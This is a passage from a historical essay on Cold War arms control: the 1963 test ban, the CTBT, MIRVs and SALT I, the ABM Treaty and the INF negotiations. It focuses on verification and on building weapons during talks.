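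The Soviet Union resumed testing first, but both governments were under pressure to do so. Kennedy had told his advisers in early August that "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon". The Arms Control Association counts 194 American tests before the moratorium and 83 Soviet ones, so the pause had preserved an American lead. A Soviet diplomat gave this lead as one reason for resuming, along with Kennedy's military build-up. Officially, the Soviet government blamed the Berlin crisis and the tests France had begun in 1960. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of attempts at cooperation between rivals, also attributes the moratorium's collapse to uncertainty about verification, domestic pressure and the wish to win over public opinion.

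### Why the treaty of 1963 left out underground tests

By 1962 an obvious way to avoid the inspection dispute was to exempt underground tests, since only a ban on those seemed to require inspectors. Each side could detect tests in the atmosphere and under water from outside the other's territory, using its own instruments. The superpowers later used such "national technical means" to check limits on missiles. Tests in space were harder to detect, but both sides were willing to accept that risk.

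The West proposed versions of a partial ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev refused because the Americans would test underground instead. In November 1961 he offered to ban tests in the air, under water and in space if everyone also observed a moratorium on underground tests until they agreed on controls. The United States and Britain rejected the offer early in 1962, a few months after the previous moratorium had ended unexpectedly.

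Several things then made a partial treaty more attractive. The tests of 1961 and 1962 raised radioactivity around the world, and some scientists warned about contaminated milk. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments. The Soviet Union was quarrelling with China, which was close to building a bomb, and the CIA thought Khrushchev wanted a treaty partly to isolate China. On 2 July 1963 he accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, without a moratorium on underground tests.

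Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July. The Western side raised a comprehensive ban again, but Khrushchev withdrew his earlier concessions on inspection, and within ten days they had agreed on a partial one. They signed it on 5 August. According to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections, the Western governments had long feared that a ban without a rigorous control system would set a bad precedent. This treaty had no control system and dealt with verification by leaving out the tests that the parties thought they could not verify.

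They were wrong about how much they could verify, or at least how soon. In the early 1960s, seismologists found that earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions of the same apparent size. By the late 1960s, Richards and Zavales write, monitoring had reached the standard that the Americans had wanted in 1963. Much of the improvement came from recording further underground tests, which a comprehensive ban would have prevented.

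Better seismology might not have been enough to secure a comprehensive ban in 1963. In April of that year, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff argued for an energetic test programme "in all environments". They later supported the partial treaty on condition that the United States kept an extensive underground programme, strong laboratories, the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly and better means of detecting violations. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the concessions had come "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". The readiness to resume atmospheric tests had by itself cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion by the time Congress ended it in 1993.

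### What the treaty changed

The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, and radioactive fallout dropped sharply. France and China did not sign and kept testing there for years, and China's last atmospheric test was in 1980. Weapons development continued through underground tests. Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* gives test totals up to September 1996 and counts the few underwater tests as atmospheric.

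| | Atmospheric | Underground |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 815 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 496 |
| Britain | 21 | 24 |
| France | 50 | 160 |
| China | 23 | 22 |

Based on these totals and the Arms Control Association's yearly figures, the United States averaged about 18 tests a year from 1945 to 1963 and about 24 a year from 1964 until its last test in 1992. The Soviet average rose from about 15 to 18. The treaty benefited public health but barely restrained the arms race. The naval treaty's treatment of cruisers was similar, but underground tests could replace atmospheric tests for most purposes, whereas cruisers were poor substitutes for battleships.

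Talks on a comprehensive ban resumed in 1977. The Federation of American Scientists records progress on a draft, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and a dispute over missile limits overshadowed the talks, which ended by 1981.

### The last French and Chinese tests

The end of the Cold War made a comprehensive ban possible. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, when France also suspended testing. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in Geneva in January 1994. In *30 years later*, Hall (2026) recalls the strain when France and China announced that they needed more tests before they could stop.

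China conducted two nuclear tests a year from 1994 to 1996. It described its programme as limited and defensive, and said it needed the last test to keep its weapons safe. Western analysts thought it was developing smaller warheads for a new generation of mobile missiles. President Jacques Chirac announced in June 1995 that France would conduct up to eight tests in the South Pacific and then sign the treaty. He wanted to finish a new submarine-missile warhead, check the reliability of existing weapons and collect data for computer simulations that would replace testing. France stopped after six tests, the last in January 1996.

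France's tests drew a much stronger reaction than China's. Rioters in Tahiti set fire to the airport terminal, consumers in several countries boycotted French goods, and Australia and New Zealand recalled their ambassadors. Japan froze most of its grant aid to China. In December 1995 the UN General Assembly strongly deplored the continuing tests.

Meanwhile, the proposed ban became stricter. Several nuclear powers had wanted to exempt very small explosions but could not agree on a limit. On 10 August 1995, France, heavily criticised for its upcoming tests, called for a ban on explosions of any size. President Bill Clinton adopted the same "zero-yield" position the next day, and Britain and Russia followed. Clinton also promised a well-funded programme of experiments and simulations to maintain American warheads, much as Kennedy had promised underground tests.

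### Did the last tests help or harm the treaty?

Their last tests probably made it easier for France and China to sign the treaty. France stopped seeking an exemption for small tests once it had decided on a final series of full-sized ones. China declared a moratorium the day after its last test, on 29 July 1996, and all five recognised nuclear powers signed when the treaty opened on 24 September. China had tested 45 times by then and the United States more than 1,000, so a halt in 1994 would have made a large gap permanent. The case is weaker for France, which had paused testing for three years and resumed after a change of president. France might have signed without the final tests, though perhaps only with an exemption.

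The tests also did diplomatic harm. China tested in May 1995, days after other states had agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, partly in return for a promise that the nuclear powers would complete a test ban and show restraint in the meantime. In August 1996 India blocked consensus on the test ban in Geneva, and the ban's supporters had to take it to the General Assembly for adoption. India complained that the nuclear powers had set no timetable for disarmament and could go on improving their weapons without explosions. This complaint was more persuasive because two states had finished their test programmes during the talks.

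India probably would not have signed the treaty even if France and China had refrained from testing during the negotiations. The nuclear powers had already conducted about 2,000 tests, some Indians wanted their own country to test, and India objected to a rule that the treaty could not enter into force until India ratified it. India tested in 1998, and Pakistan followed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, largely because of doubts about verification and the reliability of American warheads. The twelve extra tests by France and China probably had little to do with India's refusal or the Senate's vote.

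In 1963 the parties left out tests they could not check, but in 1996 they banned some of them anyway. The 1996 treaty's main network of 50 seismic stations can detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. If the formulas above still hold for such small explosions, this corresponds to about 25 tons in East Kazakhstan and 150 tons in Nevada, and a zero-yield ban forbids explosions far smaller than that. The parties probably included them because such small explosions offered less military benefit and a ban without exemptions was simpler to defend.

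The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force. By August 2026 it had 188 signatures and 179 ratifications (Gungor, 2026, *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*), but all 44 states named in the treaty must ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 (The Korea Times, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Until the treaty is in force, no party can demand an on-site inspection under it.

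States have nevertheless held fewer than a dozen tests since 1996, six of them in North Korea. Late in 2025, President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny, and said he had told the Pentagon to begin tests "on an equal basis". Russia's deputy foreign minister replied that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first, according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). At the end of August 2026, UN officials were still warning that one new test could set off a series of others.

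## Multiple-warhead missiles and the SALT I talks, 1968–1972

The test ban treaty of 1963 restricted where the nuclear powers could test their weapons, but not how many they could build. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit their long-range missiles. The talks opened in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972: a treaty restricting missile defences and a five-year freeze on missile launchers. During the talks, the United States finished testing a missile that could send several warheads to separate targets, and began to deploy it. The freeze limited launchers but not warheads, so both arsenals kept growing after it took effect.

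### What a multiple-warhead missile does

Early long-range missiles carried one warhead each. A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, is one of several warheads on the same missile, each with its own target. The term also refers to a missile that carries such warheads. In a simpler design, the MRV, or multiple reentry vehicle, several warheads fall around a single target. The Soviet Union was testing MRVs by 1969.

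Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016), based on American archives, traces the American MIRV programme to January 1965, when President Johnson authorised it. One purpose was to overwhelm any anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, since each extra warhead would use up interceptors. MIRVs were also cheap. The United States had stopped adding land-based missiles at 1,054, and MIRVs would allow it to double or triple the number of warheads on them without building more underground silos.

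MIRVs were dangerous because they gave an advantage to whoever fired first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 silos and has nothing left, while its victim still has 500 missiles. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Both sides then have a reason to shoot first in a crisis, if only because each expects the other to do so.

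This calculation assumes very accurate warheads and leaves out submarines and bombers, many of which would survive. Some American officials therefore thought the danger was exaggerated. According to *SALT II*, a chapter of the Defense Department's official history, the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1972 considered a Soviet strike on the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, extremely unlikely. The Pentagon's civilian leaders were more worried, because Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more warheads.

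### Two build-ups at once

The Soviet Union was adding silos and submarines, while the United States was increasing what its existing missiles could carry. The table combines figures from Kieninger, the Defense Department, the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) and the 1969 *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*.

| | American MIRVs | Soviet launchers | Talks |
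|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | first flight test on 16 August | about 900 silos | Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia prevents the opening |
| 1969 | seven Minuteman tests by June, 21 more planned | about 300 more silos under construction in August | exploratory talks open in Helsinki in November |
| 1970 | tests completed in the summer | forecast of 1,100 to 1,500 silos | both sides make MIRV proposals in April |
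| 1972 | deployment under way | ceiling of 1,618 silos | agreements signed in May |

The first deployment of the Minuteman III, which carried three MIRVs, is usually dated to June 1970, although Kieninger puts the first American deployments in 1971 and 1972. By either account, deployment began before the SALT I agreement.

The summer of 1968 was probably the best time to stop MIRVs, because neither side had tested one. In January 1967, State Department experts had proposed a ban on testing new weapons. Kieninger writes that Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to support a MIRV ban but kept it out of the American negotiating position to avoid a fight with the military. The Joint Chiefs approved that position only after the first MIRV test. Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia a few days later, Johnson's term ended before talks could begin, and President Nixon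 then took most of 1969 to prepare his own position. The tests continued during this 15-month delay.

By then each side most wanted to stop the programme that the other was least willing to give up. White House notes from the end of the talks, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), acknowledge that the United States had no continuing offensive programme except MIRV. It did not intend to build more land-based missiles, and its next submarine missile was not due until the 1980s. An equal freeze on launchers would therefore have restricted the Americans little and the Soviets a great deal, while a MIRV test ban would have done the reverse. Gerard Smith, who headed both the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and the American delegation, wrote in November 1969 that suspending MIRV tests was the only thing Moscow might accept in return for stopping its missile construction.

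### What satellites could count

National technical means, such as satellites, made this negotiation possible. Smith told colleagues in June 1969 that inspection had been the main obstacle to arms control since 1945, and that the new technology had partly removed it. Satellites could find missile silos and other large installations, but the CIA's director, Richard Helms, warned Nixon that clouds continuously covered more than half of the areas his agency searched. He still thought the CIA could probably give timely warning of any cheating large enough to change the strategic balance, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*.

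American monitors could also detect MIRV flight tests. But an intelligence estimate of July 1968 concluded that the monitors could not tell a deployed missile with MIRVs from an ordinary one, because satellites photographed the silo, not the warheads inside. Checking a ban on deployed MIRVs would have required inspecting missiles on Soviet territory, which Moscow refused to allow. A test ban was much easier to check, but it had to be agreed early.

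The 1972 agreements relied entirely on national technical means for verification. Each party promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or hide its forces from them. This was enough to verify the agreed limits, which all applied to large, visible objects.

### The "stop where we are" proposal

In May 1969 Smith proposed that both countries build no more launchers or missile defences and test no MIRVs or other new reentry vehicles. They could continue research and occasionally fire existing missiles to check that they still worked. At a meeting in June, recorded in the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, Smith argued that cheating is easier to detect when all such activity is banned than when some is allowed. The CIA's representative agreed that a total halt was the easiest option to verify, since any new deployment or test would be suspicious.

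ACDA estimated that under such a freeze 79 per cent of American land-based missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978, compared with 44 per cent without an agreement. It also calculated how far Soviet cheating would reduce American retaliatory capability, roughly the share of the Soviet population that surviving American weapons could kill. This would stay above 40 per cent if the Soviets added 300 missiles in violation of the freeze, and fall to 35 per cent if they added 500 ABM interceptors. Smith noted that even the lower figure exceeded the standard set by Robert McNamara, Johnson's defence secretary, so by this measure a violation would have had to be very large to be decisive.

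The Joint Chiefs objected that controlling technology was neither feasible nor desirable. Smith answered that if this was right, arms control made no sense. Laurence Lynn, of the National Security Council staff, had a better objection. With its own programmes stopped under a total freeze, the United States would worry about every ambiguous Soviet activity and could not respond without breaking the agreement itself. A total freeze would therefore need better monitoring than a partial limit, even though it would be easier to monitor.

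Nixon called the proposal "a gimmick" and compared it to a ceasefire in Vietnam. Later in the same meeting he seemed less certain, and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Earle Wheeler, why they should not stop testing for a year. Wheeler said a pause would bother him, because the Americans were not yet satisfied with their MIRVs while the Soviets might be satisfied with theirs. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, thought one could argue that a ban would affect the two sides about equally. Later that month he told Kissinger that a ban was in the American interest, but he changed his mind in September.

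In July, Smith proposed a narrower version, a mutual pause in MIRV and MRV tests if the Soviets started no new missiles. Wheeler rejected it in a memorandum of 1 August, arguing that the Soviets could still finish about 300 silos already under construction and would have less reason to conclude the talks once they had stopped the American programme. He also recalled how the Soviets had ended the nuclear test moratorium in 1961. His strongest point was that the Soviets had watched successful American tests and, if they concluded that the technology already worked, would be suspicious of an American offer to stop. Continued testing was making a pause both less useful and harder to propose.

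### The two MIRV proposals of 1970

Neither side raised MIRVs when the talks opened in Helsinki. Nixon had forbidden his delegation to do so, and the Soviets may have expected the Americans to raise the subject first because the United States was about to deploy the weapon. Smith had told Nixon a week earlier that MIRV was "about 70% of the issue". Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative on the delegation, disagreed. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, reports that he feared that without MIRVs the United States might face a three-to-one Soviet advantage in throw weight, the total payload that a missile force can deliver.

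In March 1970 the White House prepared for the first full round of talks, in Vienna. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, Kissinger (1970) ordered officials to develop four options, only one of which banned MIRVs. Spiers (1970) preferred that option's combination of a MIRV ban and very low ABM levels, arguing in a State Department memorandum, *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, that it would best serve American security. Spiers wanted the delegation to find out what the Soviets would accept, and did not insist on an immediate ban.

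In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution by Edward Brooke, a Republican, that called for immediately suspending deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. The resolution did not bind the president, and MIRV tests continued. Nixon still had to show that he had considered a MIRV ban, and the U.S. delegation proposed one in Vienna that month. The Soviets replied with a proposal for a different ban.

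| | Testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | banned | allowed | banned | required |
| Soviet proposal | allowed | banned | banned | none |

Each side proposed a MIRV ban that left it free to do what it most needed. The American version would have banned testing before the Soviets had tested a MIRV, while the United States kept what it had learned from its own tests and could go on making and storing MIRVs. The Soviets also objected to the inspectors. The Soviet version would have let their engineers catch up through testing while the United States could not make MIRVs, and the Americans would have had no way to check what Soviet factories were making.

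Kieninger argues, with good evidence, that Nixon and Kissinger designed the American offer to fail. In October 1969 Nixon told Kissinger that MIRV was the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". An advisory committee chaired by John McCloy, a former senior official, thought American intelligence could monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors, and Kissinger's own scientific advisers agreed. McCloy complained to Nixon that the demand for inspection made the offer look unreasonable.

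The White House notes of 1972 defend the offer on the ground that it covered testing and deployment, the activities that were easiest to verify. This is true of testing, but satellites could not check deployment. Nitze had a more serious concern. MIRVs were insurance against Soviet missile defences, and he doubted that the United States could tell whether the Soviets were expanding their radars or adapting anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down warheads. The Soviets' counterproposal was no more generous, so American insincerity may not be the only reason the ban failed.

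The United States finished its MIRV tests that summer, so a ban on further flights would have restrained only the Soviets. According to Kieninger, they would consider nothing less than a complete ban on testing, production and deployment. American monitors could still have verified a test ban against the Soviet Union, which did not test a MIRV until three years later, in 1973. But the Soviets could no longer use flight tests, the easiest point of control, to check whether the United States was giving up a weapon it had already proved. This imbalance was enough to make a simple test ban unacceptable.

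### The ceilings and the warheads

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement froze launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. It allowed more submarine missiles only as replacements for older weapons.

| | Land-based launchers | Submarine launchers | Maximum submarine launchers after replacements |
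|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,054 | 656 | 710 |
| Soviet Union | 1,618 | 740 | 950 |

(The Defense Department's history gives the American maximum as 744, but the agreement's protocol says 710.)

The Soviet build-up had raised the limit that the United States would accept. In April 1970 the United States had proposed a limit of 1,710 launchers, its own total, followed by cuts of 100 a year for seven years. Two years later it accepted a Soviet total of 2,358, 38 per cent higher, with no cuts. Nixon's officials knew this would be hard to defend at home. One of them, Marshall Wright, predicted that most Americans would ask why, if their country needed a building programme, it had not had one.

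The administration answered that the United States was ahead in warheads, which the agreement did not limit. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the permitted American missiles amounted to about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the Soviets. These figures probably described the forces each side was expected to have later, because the Americans had not finished installing MIRVs and the Soviets had none. Kissinger told senators the same month that the agreement had confined the competition to technology, where he thought the United States had a significant advantage.

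The United States did have an advantage in warheads, but it did not last as Kissinger had hoped. The Soviets tested MIRVs in 1973 and began to deploy them in 1974. Kieninger writes that they then added about 500 warheads a year to their land-based missiles. The first row below uses figures from the White House notes. The second is a rough estimate that assumes one warhead per Soviet silo in 1973 and six years of growth at Kieninger's rate.

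| | Missiles | Warheads before MIRVs spread | Warheads afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Minuteman force | 1,000 | about 1,100 | 2,100 |
| Soviet land-based force, 1973 to the end of 1979 | about 1,600 | about 1,600 | about 4,600 |

Both countries could achieve this growth without adding a silo. Some American intelligence projections were much higher, at up to 14,000 Soviet land-based warheads by the mid-1980s. Gerard Smith had warned in June 1969 that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Unlike the cruisers built after the Washington naval treaty, MIRVs increased the danger posed by the same weapons that the agreement limited.

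Kissinger soon tried to recover what he had given up. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (Kissinger, 1973), he offered Nixon several ways to limit MIRVs, one of which would have kept them off Soviet land-based missiles while the United States retained its advantage. Brezhnev flatly rejected a freeze of this kind in May. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". By November 1974 the parties were negotiating how many launchers with MIRVs to allow, and Brezhnev and President Ford agreed in outline on 1,320 for each side.

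Limits on MIRVs could still be verified. Under the SALT II treaty of 1979, every missile of a type tested with MIRVs counted as carrying them. This rule avoided the need to look inside silos, but it worked only for a high ceiling on MIRVs and could not restore a ban.

### Kissinger's explanation

In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger later acknowledged that MIRVs had "doomed the SALT approach". He noted that Johnson had decided to proceed with them, though the decision became irrevocable under Nixon. He gave three reasons for going ahead: MIRV was the only funded strategic offensive programme that could counter the Soviet build-up, the administration doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future, and the Soviets had ignored American hints that the two sides should discuss a ban.

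The first reason is the strongest. Congress was hostile to military spending during the Vietnam War, so giving up MIRVs might have left Nixon with nothing to trade for a limit on Soviet silos. But MIRVs were useful as a bargaining chip only while he was willing to give them up. He was determined to keep them and did not trade them.

The second reason is hard to reconcile with the advice he had at the time. McNamara had warned in January 1968 that accurate MIRVs on the large Soviet SS-9 missile could destroy Minuteman silos. In 1969, ACDA predicted that each SS-9 could carry as many as eight warheads by 1978, so 400 of them could aim 3,200 warheads at about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Other officials doubted these forecasts, but both were available before the United States finished its tests.

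Both delegations stayed silent in Helsinki about a ban on multiple-warhead missiles, the Americans on Nixon's orders. The formal American offer that followed contained a condition the White House expected Moscow to refuse. Kissinger's account may be accurate about the hints he gave Soviet diplomats in private, but it omits how little authority the official negotiators had to find out whether a ban was possible.

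### Did the Safeguard missile defence produce the ABM Treaty?

Safeguard was a second American programme that went ahead during the talks, and its supporters credit it with a success. Nixon announced it in March 1969. It would have had 12 sites, 19 radars and several hundred interceptor missiles. In August 1969 it survived in the Senate by one vote. *America's Cold Warrior* describes its primary purpose as giving American negotiators leverage, and Nitze, who had lobbied for it, approved of using it as a bargaining chip.

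The ABM Treaty of May 1972 limited each country to two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The United States therefore gave up most of Safeguard. In 1974 the parties reduced the limit to one site each, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

The sequence of events gives some support to the bargaining-chip argument. When Johnson urged the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, to start arms talks in June 1967, Kosygin repeatedly changed the subject. Johnson then decided to build a limited missile defence called Sentinel, Safeguard's predecessor, and a year after the meeting Kosygin agreed to exchange views on strategic weapons. Once the talks began, the Soviets were eager to restrict American defences because an ABM system could have threatened their ability to retaliate and they wanted to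 avoid a costly race in defensive weapons.

However, Kosygin may have been waiting for the Soviet Union to catch up. Kieninger writes that Kremlin leaders were in the middle of a huge build-up in 1967 and wanted to negotiate only after reaching parity. By mid-1968 they were much closer to it, so they might have agreed to talk even if the Americans had not planned a defence.

Safeguard was probably also no longer needed to secure the treaty after April 1970. That month, the Soviets quickly accepted an American proposal to limit ABM systems to the two capitals. They then suggested a separate ABM agreement through Kissinger's private channel. The University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* reports that they formally proposed one in December. In July 1971 their chief negotiator explored a complete ABM ban, but Nixon refused to pursue it because he wanted to keep Safeguard. The final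 treaty thus permitted more defences than earlier terms the Soviets had been willing to accept. By continuing the programme, the United States gained the right to build a site that it had little lasting use for.

Safeguard may have given the United States leverage to obtain the freeze on launchers, and the case for this is stronger than the case that it caused the ABM Treaty. Kissinger rejected a separate ABM agreement because he wanted to use Soviet interest in one to obtain limits on offensive missiles. In the spring of 1971 the Soviets agreed to negotiate the two together, and the Interim Agreement followed. If Nixon had accepted the ABM deal in 1970, the Soviets could have gone on adding silos and submarines without any agreed limit. Any such leverage depended on Congress continuing to fund Safeguard. Nitze feared that it would stop, and the Soviets could see that it might.

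Safeguard was easier to trade than MIRV because most of it had not yet been built, and its radars and launch sites would be visible, so the Soviet Union could see whether the United States had given it up. The ABM Treaty also removed a main justification for MIRVs, since they would no longer face a large Soviet defence, but deployment continued. The MIRV programme had begun partly as insurance against missile defences and had since become the basis of Nixon's claim that the United States was still ahead.

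### What a testing halt in 1969 could have achieved

A mutual halt in the spring or summer of 1969 would have come after at least seven American tests of MIRVs on Minuteman, with 21 more planned. It could not have erased what American engineers had learned, but it might have kept the military from relying on a weapon it was not yet satisfied with. It would also have stopped the Soviets four years before their first MIRV test. If both sides had kept to it, far more of their land-based missiles would have remained safe from a first strike.

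The risk of a surprise was small. The United States needed about two years from its first MIRV test to finish testing, and the Soviets later took about a year from their first test to deployment. A Soviet breakout would probably have required a series of flights that American monitors could see, at a time when American engineers were ahead. The United States would have had more time to respond, relative to the danger, than it had when the Soviets resumed nuclear testing in 1961. Wheeler did raise the possibility of disguised tests, and Soviet MRV flights would have made it harder to decide what counted as a MIRV. A halt would therefore have had to cover both MRVs and MIRVs. Wheeler pointed out that this would also have stopped operational tests of the Polaris A3, the main American submarine missile.

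A testing halt alone would not have limited the number of missiles. The Soviets could have finished the silos they had begun and built missiles with more throw weight, ready to carry MIRVs if the halt collapsed. Preventing this would have also required a freeze on launchers, which was why Smith had combined the two. The Soviets had rejected an American proposal for a freeze in 1964, when they were far behind. In 1969 they were close to parity in silos but still behind in MIRVs, so they might have welcomed a halt in American tests or suspected an attempt to preserve the American lead. Nixon never let Smith make the offer, so we don't know how the Soviets would have responded.

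## Missiles in Europe: deployment during the INF talks, 1979–1987

The SALT agreements limited the missiles that the superpowers aimed at each other, but not the shorter-range ones that the Soviet Union aimed at Western Europe. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing these with a much better model, the SS-20. In December 1979 NATO responded by offering to negotiate and planning to deploy new American missiles in Europe if the negotiations failed. They failed at first, and the American missiles began to arrive in November 1983. Four years later the superpowers agreed to destroy all their missiles of this class. This history is the strongest case for the view that building weapons during talks can help produce a limit.

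### The double-track decision

The SS-20 had a range of about 5,000 kilometres, just below the SALT II treaty's 5,500-kilometre threshold for intercontinental missiles. It carried three warheads, and its mobile launcher could stay hidden until shortly before firing. The older SS-4 and SS-5 had one warhead each, were less accurate and took longer to prepare for launch.

*The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) reports that American officials were not greatly worried about the Soviet SS-20 missiles because they already had long-range weapons and nuclear-armed aircraft to counter them. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, thought this was not enough. In a speech in October 1977, he warned that the Soviet advantage in Europe mattered more once the superpowers were equal in long-range weapons. If a Soviet attack hit only Europe, an American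 president might be unwilling to risk American cities by striking back from the United States.

NATO's ministers adopted the "double-track" decision on 12 December 1979. The United States would seek limits on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) while preparing to deploy 572 single-warhead missiles: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles. NATO (1979) called the commitment to deploy "the foundation for the pursuit of serious negotiations" and required any limits to be verifiable and equal for both sides. Its communiqué set no date, but German History in Documents and Images' *NATO’s Dual-Track Decision* (1979) explains that deployment would start in 1983 if the Soviet Union had not stopped deploying SS-20s by then.

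The United States did not yet have these missiles. Its engineers still had to extend the Pershing's range from about 800 kilometres to 1,800 and mount the navy's Tomahawk cruise missile on a truck. NATO therefore opened the talks with a plan and a production schedule as its bargaining chip, much as the United States had used the Safeguard missile defence in SALT I.

The Soviet Union kept deploying SS-20s throughout the first two years of talks. It eventually destroyed its whole stock of 654, including those not ready to fire.

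### Two years of deadlock

Formal talks opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981. Twelve days earlier, President Ronald Reagan had announced the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-4s, SS-5s and SS-20s. Moscow would have given up existing missiles in return for the cancellation of a deployment that had not begun. Most analysts thought the proposal had no chance, and some of its supporters in Washington seem to have liked it for that reason. Others argued that Moscow would not negotiate seriously until the American missiles arrived, so NATO should first win over the public.

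The Soviets proposed that each side reduce its medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe to 600 by 1985 and 300 by 1990. They counted British and French weapons in the Western total, so the United States could not have deployed any new missiles and would have had to withdraw aircraft.

Moscow also proposed freezing deployments at roughly their existing levels. In October 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered to withdraw some missiles from the western Soviet Union if NATO deployed none, and in 1985 the Soviets called for a moratorium on new deployments. Any freeze before November 1983 would have left the Soviet Union with hundreds of warheads on these missiles and the United States with none, which was incompatible with NATO's demand for equal ceilings and equal rights.

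In the summer of 1982 the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, tried to break the deadlock without authorisation. During a walk in the woods near Geneva, he suggested to his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, that each side keep 75 launchers in Europe. The United States would deploy only cruise missiles, which flew more slowly than the Pershing II ballistic missile, and the Soviet Union could keep 90 more SS-20s in Asia. The Pentagon's civilian leadership objected that the deal would block American ballistic missiles but not Soviet ones. Moscow did not support the deal either.

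The table gives the main proposals in warheads, based on Bohlen and colleagues.

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| American zero option, November 1981 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk in the woods, summer 1982 | 225 in Europe, 270 in Asia | 300 in Europe, no Pershing IIs |
| American interim offer, early 1983 | 450 worldwide | 450 worldwide |
| American offer, autumn 1983 | 420 worldwide | 420 worldwide |
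| Soviet offer, autumn 1983 | 572 fewer than it had | 0 |
| Soviet offer, October 1985 | 729 in Europe | 100 to 120 cruise missiles, for a limited time |
| Soviet suggestion, 1986 | 100 in Europe | 100 in Europe, no Pershing IIs |
| American draft, March 1987 | 100 worldwide, none in Europe | 100 worldwide, none in Europe |
| Treaty, December 1987 | 0 | 0 |

The Soviet offer of autumn 1983 shows how a build-up can make a concession easier. Moscow offered to give up 572 warheads, roughly the number that 190 SS-20s carried, if the United States cancelled 572 of its own. Moscow would have kept the rest of its force, so the more SS-20s it deployed beforehand, the less such a cut would have weakened it.

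The Soviets had little reason to offer more while they thought Western voters might stop the deployment. All five countries that had agreed to host the missiles faced large protests. About 250,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981. Nitze himself had proposed his compromise partly because he doubted that NATO could stay united without an agreement. Each side was waiting to see whether the other would give way, as in Fearon's model of bargaining.

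### The walkout and the return

The first cruise missiles reached Britain in November 1983, and the Soviets ignored them. When the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany later that month, the Soviets walked out of the INF talks. They also broke off the separate talks on long-range weapons and threatened "analogous measures".

Deployment continued through 1984, and the protest movements lost momentum. By the end of the year, the Soviet government was quietly signalling that it wanted to talk again. In January 1985 the two foreign ministers agreed to resume the INF negotiations alongside talks on long-range weapons and on missile defence in space. The talks opened in March, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader.

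Gorbachev then gave up the Soviet conditions one at a time. In October 1985 he indicated that he might accept an INF agreement without progress in the other two negotiations, and he stopped demanding compensation for British and French weapons. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 he proposed removing all INF missiles from Europe, with a small force remaining elsewhere. The summit failed over Reagan's planned missile defence, and Gorbachev did not separate INF from missile defence again until 1987. Japan objected to leaving SS-20s in Asia, and the Soviets could also have moved those missiles back to Europe. In July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to eliminate them everywhere.

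The Soviets went further and proposed a ban on missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres, in which they had a large advantage. They included the SS-23, although they had long insisted that its range was below 500 kilometres. In return they wanted West Germany to scrap its 72 older Pershing missiles. The United States would not put an ally's weapons in the treaty, so Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised separately to eliminate them.

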